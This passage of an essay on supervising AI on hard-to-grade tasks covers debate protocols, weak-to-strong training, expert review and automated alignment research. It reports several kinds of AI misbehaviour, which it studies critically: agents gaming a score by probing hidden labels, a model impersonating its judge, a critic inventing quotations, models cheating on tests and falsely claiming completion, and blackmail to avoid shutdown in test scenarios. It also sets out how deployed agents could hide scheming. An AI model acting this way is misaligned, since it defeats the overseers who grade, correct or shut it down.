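Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each statement a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole argument no chance of being correct, because it also predicts that exactly one statement is false. The prover can't identify the false statement either. If it picks a statement at random, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. After another round like this, the error is about one point, so the prover gets almost no reward.

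The paper proves two guarantees. A prover that answers honestly and has a suitable argument can win against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average and needs only moderately more computing than the prover. In symbols, the honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while for any prover some estimator can keep the expected reward to at most

P(prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

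Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, ρ measures how fragile the argument is, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more compute. If ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.009 plus η. If training found a good enough estimator, developers could therefore tell from the average reward whether training had worked, without grading any full answers.

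An argument is suitable if the prover can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing.

For example, suppose eight of twelve trials found that exercise programmes reduced falls, and the briefing concludes that most trials found a benefit. This conclusion is false only if at least two of the eight results are wrong. If each has an ε chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. If the trials had split seven to five, one error would be enough and ρ would be 7.

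A correct but unstable argument loses because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because people should distrust an argument that depends on the exact values of many rough judgements. Three of them traced an error in the original main theorem to the definition of stability, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects the error.

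The guarantee may require a very large estimator if each step of an argument has many subclaims. The bound on the estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. A trained model may work at a far smaller size than the bound. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and more computing wouldn't correct their mistakes.

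### Debates before weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether debates help people judge questions outside their expertise. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

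The starting accuracy was so low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debates corrected some of these beliefs, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time still provides a very noisy training signal, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. Combining judges by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris warns that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury whose members share a bias can make errors worse.

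Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on five critic-judge pairs of models assessing answers to coding and logic problems. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In these pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy.

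In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges often summarised the criticism instead of testing it. One judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. Further rebuttals made no difference in any pair, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first objection. The explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

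These experiments test the judge's verdicts but don't train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress and to train a comparison model.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
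|---|---|---|
| Weak judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Weak judge also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near the peak |
| Solution's final answer is correct | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The stability is more useful than the two extra points, since developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly nine in ten solutions contained these comments.

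Training taught the critic to attack nearly everything, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. In early tests without a word limit, it won most debates because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle mistake. They think that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

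They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critic then learned to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the writer reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may help training more with a weak judge than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

Another experiment bears on the claim that honesty should win. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Knowing the correct verdict was therefore not enough for the critic to persuade this judge. All these results come from mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on tasks without a definite answer.

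### Putting the pieces back together

A table settled the dispute over 24%, but it wouldn't settle many other disputes about the briefing. For example, if the trials took place in large cities, the critic could argue that their results don't apply to a rural county. The director can't look up the answer, and experts might disagree. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods assume a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, when some subtasks will still be fuzzy. Breaking up a task is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but it's an open question whether they do for the research tasks the AI Security Institute has in mind.

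Their second objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. Someone must still combine the parts into an overall conclusion, and errors in the evidence may be correlated.

Suppose four trials all found that the programme works. Before reading them, the director gave the programme a 50% chance of working. There is a 10% chance that all four trials share a flaw in how they count falls that would make any programme look effective. Otherwise, each trial has a 75% chance of finding a benefit if the programme works and a 25% chance if it doesn't.

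A single trial then has a 77.5% chance of finding a benefit if the programme works and a 32.5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who treats the four trials as independent multiplies these odds:

(0.775/0.325)⁴ ≈ 32

This leaves about a 3% chance that the programme doesn't work. The correct calculation allows for the shared flaw:

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75⁴)/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25⁴) ≈ 3.7

The chance that the programme doesn't work is really about 21%, seven times higher, although the director assessed each trial correctly.

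In the usual form of debate, the conclusion follows logically from its supporting statements, so it is true if they all are. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator describe how subclaims depend on each other, but the prover still has to divide the question so that definite answers to the subclaims would settle it. Definite answers about four trials still leave the director with a probability. Irving co-authored both papers, so he is also among the critics of the methods he helped invent. A model could avoid some of the difficulty by choosing the two or three most important studies for the director to weigh, but then she has to trust its choice.

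### Learning from a weaker teacher

The other option is to leave the hard task ungraded. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a capable model can learn from a less capable one and outperform its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a future AI that knows more than they do.

This can work if the student already has the right concept and the teacher's mistakes don't fit any other simple pattern. Suppose the teacher is a small model that labels which of two briefings is better, and 30% of its labels are wrong at random. If the better briefing is always the more candid one, the rule "choose the more candid briefing" agrees with 70% of the labels, and no other simple rule does as well. A student that learns this rule will choose the better briefing in every pair.

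Now suppose the teacher always prefers the more confident briefing, which is better 70% of the time. The teacher is as accurate as before, but the rule "choose the more confident briefing" now matches every label. A student that learns this rule is no better than its teacher. People's errors are often systematic in this way, and a language model has been trained on enough human writing to recognise the pattern.

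Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones.

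The result depends on what counts as the bottom of the gap. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of a gap, but they measured from the model trained without a critic:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The weak judge solved 66.7% of the problems on its own. With that score as the baseline, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap, and training with debate recovered 76%. The critic added two percentage points of accuracy regardless of which baseline is used.

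### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to raise the PGR. The teacher was a chatbot with half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to choose the better of two chatbot responses. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared findings. The agents sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

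Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, compares the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions before training to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. It corrects those labels, trains the student on the result, and then repeats this with the improved student. Like consistency training, it relies heavily on what the student has already learned.

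The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Some trained many copies that differed only in their random starting conditions, then kept the one that scored best.
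- Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

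Even if the 0.97 is legitimate, it overstates what weak supervision achieved. The student trained on weak labels, but the agents chose its training method with unlimited access to scores based on correct labels. No such scores exist for a task that nobody can grade. Testing a finished method on a new task is more informative. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

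The agents could make rapid progress because the PGR is a clear, measurable target. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train such agents for parts of alignment research that are harder to measure, such as planning a project.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Many AI companies are making a broader bet that training on enough checkable tasks will improve models at everything else. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel why he expects this. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text did poorly on other kinds. Models that learned from a broad sample of the internet began to do things nobody had trained them to do, such as estimating a house's price from a list of sizes and prices. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening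 in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

He told Patel that "substantial generalization" to tasks that can't be verified is already visible. He is almost certain that it will go far enough. Most of his remaining doubt concerns such tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he still expects partial transfer.

Bowkis and colleagues, who attribute models' good writing to direct training instead of transfer, point out that if nobody can grade the intended task, nobody can directly observe whether the skill has carried over. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts transfer or a better way to grade the task, such as debate.

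For the briefing, developers could train a model to predict trial results from trial designs, hoping that it learns to judge the quality of evidence. These predictions are easy to grade, but if journals tend to publish trials that found a benefit, the model will learn to predict benefits because doing so improves its score. A model that predicts published results well could therefore overestimate the programme's benefits.

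In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel raises another doubt, based on Amodei's remark that models trained on short texts can get worse when they have to work with long ones. Patel asks why skill should carry over from office tasks to building a company if it doesn't always carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark and treats the strength of transfer as an open empirical question.

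In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. His report concerns research on scalable oversight, so it counts more directly against the first option than against Amodei's view of broad training. Leike guesses that progress was limited because reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has reliable labels. If he is right, that counts against broad training too, because a model that learns to reason better from mathematics won't improve much on those tasks either.

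But reliable labels are easiest to get for judgements that people can make quickly, and long reasoning is least likely to help with those. Deciding how far four flawed trials support a programme takes careful reasoning, and few people can label such judgements reliably. The tests that Leike describes may therefore provide little evidence on whether reasoning would improve the briefing.

Ability seems more likely than honesty to transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. A model that gets better at mathematics and coding will probably also get better at detecting inconsistencies in a trial's numbers. Whether it reports them to the director depends on what else its training rewarded.

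### Habits that spread

Checkable tasks can teach bad habits if the checks have loopholes. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat in coding environments used for training. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour became much less common. This suggests that the model generalised less from the cheating itself than from doing something it treated as forbidden.

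Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the danger similarly. If a coding agent earns reward by changing the tests that its code has to pass, it may learn that any means of reaching a goal is acceptable. They regard preventing this as the main reason to train with debate, ahead of teaching honesty directly through debates. Their experiments measured accuracy and judge hacking, so they don't show whether debate stops bad habits from spreading.

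Models released in 2026 still sometimes cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These tests show that models still cheat on the kind of task where they could have learned to do so, but not how far the cheating spreads to other kinds of task.

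Developers can also train models out of bad behaviour. Leike reports that most of the heavily trained models of early 2025 would use blackmail in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example responses, training scenarios and data for its reward models, and this kind of behaviour fell to almost zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In later work, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

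These corrections worked on behaviour that people or judge models could recognise. A model that has learned to satisfy whatever check it faces could still write a briefing like the one that met all five of the director's criteria but misled her.

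## How can errors be found when there is no reliable measure of success?

To catch a briefing like that, the director could ask epidemiologists to read a random sample of the briefings that met all her criteria. If they read 50 and reject 20, then about 40% of the briefings that meet her criteria fall short of the epidemiologists' standards, give or take 14 percentage points.

### When tests and experts disagree

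Software provides some of the best measurements of this gap, because people can both test code and read it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made an early comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to merge.

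Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, too few to estimate how often a passing patch is unusable. But all four had faults the tests missed. They all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original task took. The two projects have strict standards, so the gap between passing tests and being usable may be smaller elsewhere.

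In a follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed patches without knowing which ones came from people. They reviewed 296 patches that AI wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, and 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad.

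To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after the adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 10% of bad ones, the adjusted score in the example falls from 50% to 41%, so the true gap could be larger.

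The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

The gap also appears with a later model. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how Northwestern University researchers tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs. The newest model tested stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. One patch to the programming language PHP raised an error whenever an input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also blocked inputs that PHP should accept.

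The stricter tests also gave some wrong results. One agent wrote a correct fix and a test for it, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark counted the fix as a failure. The director should therefore also have epidemiologists read some of the briefings that failed her criteria.

### Blind comparison with professionals

Experts can also compare a model's work with a professional's, which doesn't require an automatic score. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work, which typically took them about seven hours per task. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled work from the professional and the models. Each comparison took more than an hour.

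The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In updated results, several models passed 50% and the best reached about 74%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to rank newer models with Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, and each rating has a margin of error of more than 20 points, so these three are practically tied. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them outperforms a professional.

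A high win rate can hide a few terrible failures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 3% of its losing work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% as unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, they reversed the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work.

To measure how often graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and ½ for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

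1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Graders who picked one of the three verdicts at random would agree about 56% of the time. Judge models can also agree with each other without being right. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used a different measure of agreement, three of them gave the same verdict on 72–77% of GDPval comparisons.

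The agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate the experts are. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently gives the correct verdict 82% of the time. Two experts then agree with probability

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70

Now suppose the profession's prevailing opinion is wrong on 30% of tasks, and each expert independently follows it 82% of the time. Experts still agree 70% of the time, but each is correct only 63% of the time:

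0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 ≈ 0.63

Appearance is one possible source of shared error. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Professionals are right to care about layout, but a well-formatted briefing with a wrong estimate could still win. Experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so this method gets noisier as models improve.

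GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a task open-ended. Its instructions are detailed, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length and it had to work out the missing context itself. The director's request for a balanced briefing is more like the shortened instructions.

### Testing the supervisors

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model with whatever help the researchers want to test. Experts, who take no part in the supervision, then check the results.

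Suppose the director's office staff label 100 briefings acceptable or unacceptable, and epidemiologists then do the same. If the staff agree with the epidemiologists on 60 briefings without help and on 75 with an AI critic, the critic has reduced the number of disagreements from 40 to 25. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions more accurately than the assistant alone or people without it. The debate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 also tested non-experts on questions with known answers.

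Bowkis and colleagues recommend sandwiching for research tasks that a specialist can judge easily but other people can't. They also suggest having one team use an AI agent to plant mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team look for them with AI assistance. If the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted mistakes, their detection rate is 80%. But they may miss far more than 20% of the mistakes in work by a model trained on their approval, because training has already removed many of the mistakes they would notice.

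### Questions answered after training

Researchers can avoid relying on today's expert opinion by using questions that later evidence has settled. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research completed after the agents' training data ends. For the briefing, researchers could check the model's judgement of earlier studies against a large trial whose result it hasn't seen. Older models can be tested on more questions, because more research has finished since their training ended.

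Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and drafts from part of a completed project and asking it to continue. Researchers could then compare its choices and results with those of the original team. This tests more of the research process than a single prediction does, though an agent might reasonably choose a different route.

An agent with internet access can spoil such a test by looking up the answer. In the security study that Help Net Security describes, one agent found the official fix online within its first four actions. Another had access to the project's history and copied an earlier, related fix almost line for line. METR excluded several attempts from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human developer's solution.

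Even without leaks, a small test gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a model answers 65 of 100 independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The model can also get the right answer through bad reasoning, or the wrong one because the earlier evidence was misleading. A trial result shows whether the programme reduced falls, but not whether the briefing explained the evidence fairly or gave enough weight to the cost.

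| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of high-scoring work | Faults that the automatic score omits | Faults that the reviewers don't notice |
| Blind comparison with professionals | Whether experts prefer the model's work | Faults that the model and the professional share |
| Sandwiching | Whether assistance improves non-experts' judgement | Errors that mislead experts as well |
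| Questions answered after training | Wrong predictions, even if experts made them too | Mistakes in how experts interpret the later evidence |

Expert review, comparisons between answers and later evidence do not reliably reveal an error that experts still share. Later evidence can expose an error that every expert once made, as it did with the belief in the aether, but experts still decide which results to trust and what they imply. If epidemiologists all overlook the same flaw in how trials count falls, they may approve a briefing that overlooks it, prefer that briefing to a better one, and treat the result of a large new trial as the correct answer, even though the trial has the same flaw.

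### AI agents that do alignment research

Such errors could do the most damage in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies hope that agents will take over much of this research. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents help people estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence looks good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

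Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead developers to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research:

1. **Researchers see alignment only through proxies.** They can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use honesty tests, experiments on other models and measurements of a model's internal activity, then judge what the results imply.
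2. **People make systematic mistakes in that judgement.** Agents that learn from people's judgements will make similar mistakes.
3. **Reviewers will find the agents' remaining mistakes hard to spot.** Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is taking a test. They can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
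4. **The evidence may be less independent than it looks.** Ten papers can all suggest that a system is safe because they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.
5. **Deployment may come before correction.** In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Here, developers could deploy a scheming system before anyone finds the mistake, with catastrophic results.

The argument shows how the plan could fail but includes no estimate of how likely this is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. They worry that the same methods may stop working on more capable systems, and that a reassuring assessment would look much the same whether or not it contained a serious mistake.

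Jan Leike had already made a more optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike argues that people only need to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as they do, which can then work on more capable systems, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Researchers could still read and understand this model's work because it would be at about human level in their own field.

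Leike also argues that researchers can already measure much of their progress. They can score weak-to-strong methods by the performance gap recovered. For released models, they use automated auditing, in which one model tries to elicit misbehaviour from another and a judge model scores the result. In other areas, researchers could write a rubric, optimise against it and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

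Anthropic's results support the claim that agents can make rapid progress on measurable problems. The company's Claude agents developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception, and tested each method on public benchmarks. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen during development.

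For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the released version of Opus 4.8, which closed 72%. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, though it may have missed others.

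Unseen benchmarks can show that a method works only on the benchmarks used to develop it, but they can't reveal a failure that none of them measures. Anthropic accepts that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover. It also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. The results therefore support Leike's claim about measurement more than they answer the first step of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which is about how well such measurements reflect a system's behaviour when the stakes are high.

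A response published below *Alignment is not solved* focuses on correlated errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and fail to notice it. The response adds that reviewers can't inspect only the fuzzy judgements, because these occur throughout the project.

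One of Leike's suggested safeguards is to have models replicate the most interesting results many times. This helps less when the replications come from copies of one model, because the copies share biases. Replication by human teams or by models from other developers would help more, as long as their mistakes differ.

People can also disagree about work they understand. The human-written patches in METR's 2026 study changed about 17 lines of code on average, yet maintainers rejected about a third of them. The maintainers thought most of the rejected patches were nearly ready to merge, so much of the disagreement was probably about details. But a safety assessment may depend on thousands of such details.

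To reduce how much people must check, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these studies and predict the conclusions of the original research. The accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People could then examine the new studies closely. However, if the second agent shares the original researchers' mistakes, it may predict their wrong conclusions accurately.

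Leike agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that current methods may fail once people can no longer understand what models do. They disagree mainly about whether researchers can find a human-level system's serious errors before relying on it to align a more capable one.

### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano applies a similar worry to society as a whole. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if someone wants to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, no quick result will show which advice was best, so the adviser has to understand the question.

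Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goals by making trial and error far more powerful. Police forces could make people feel safer by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. At first, people would notice such problems and improve the measures, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

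The sycophantic update to GPT-4o fits the early part of this forecast, including people noticing the problem and correcting it. Benchmark developers have also responded to the gap between tests and expert review. Artificial Analysis now runs a coding benchmark of 132 tasks that grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. The GDPval results show that models have improved at work that experts judge, as well as work that a program can check.

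Christiano predicted a widening gap, so changes over time are better evidence than a single comparison. In METR's 2026 study, models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the scores maintainers gave them, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may be growing, but the study is too small to establish that. It also covers only software, where experts can judge the work much sooner than anyone could judge a social policy.

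Widespread use of AI can make its real effects harder to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes METR's attempt to repeat an experiment on programmers' productivity. The original, which used data from early 2025, found that experienced developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. For the new experiment, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably made AI look less useful than it was, and they no longer consider the data reliable. The director could face the same difficulty if every county came to rely on AI briefings, because she would have no county without them to compare with her own.
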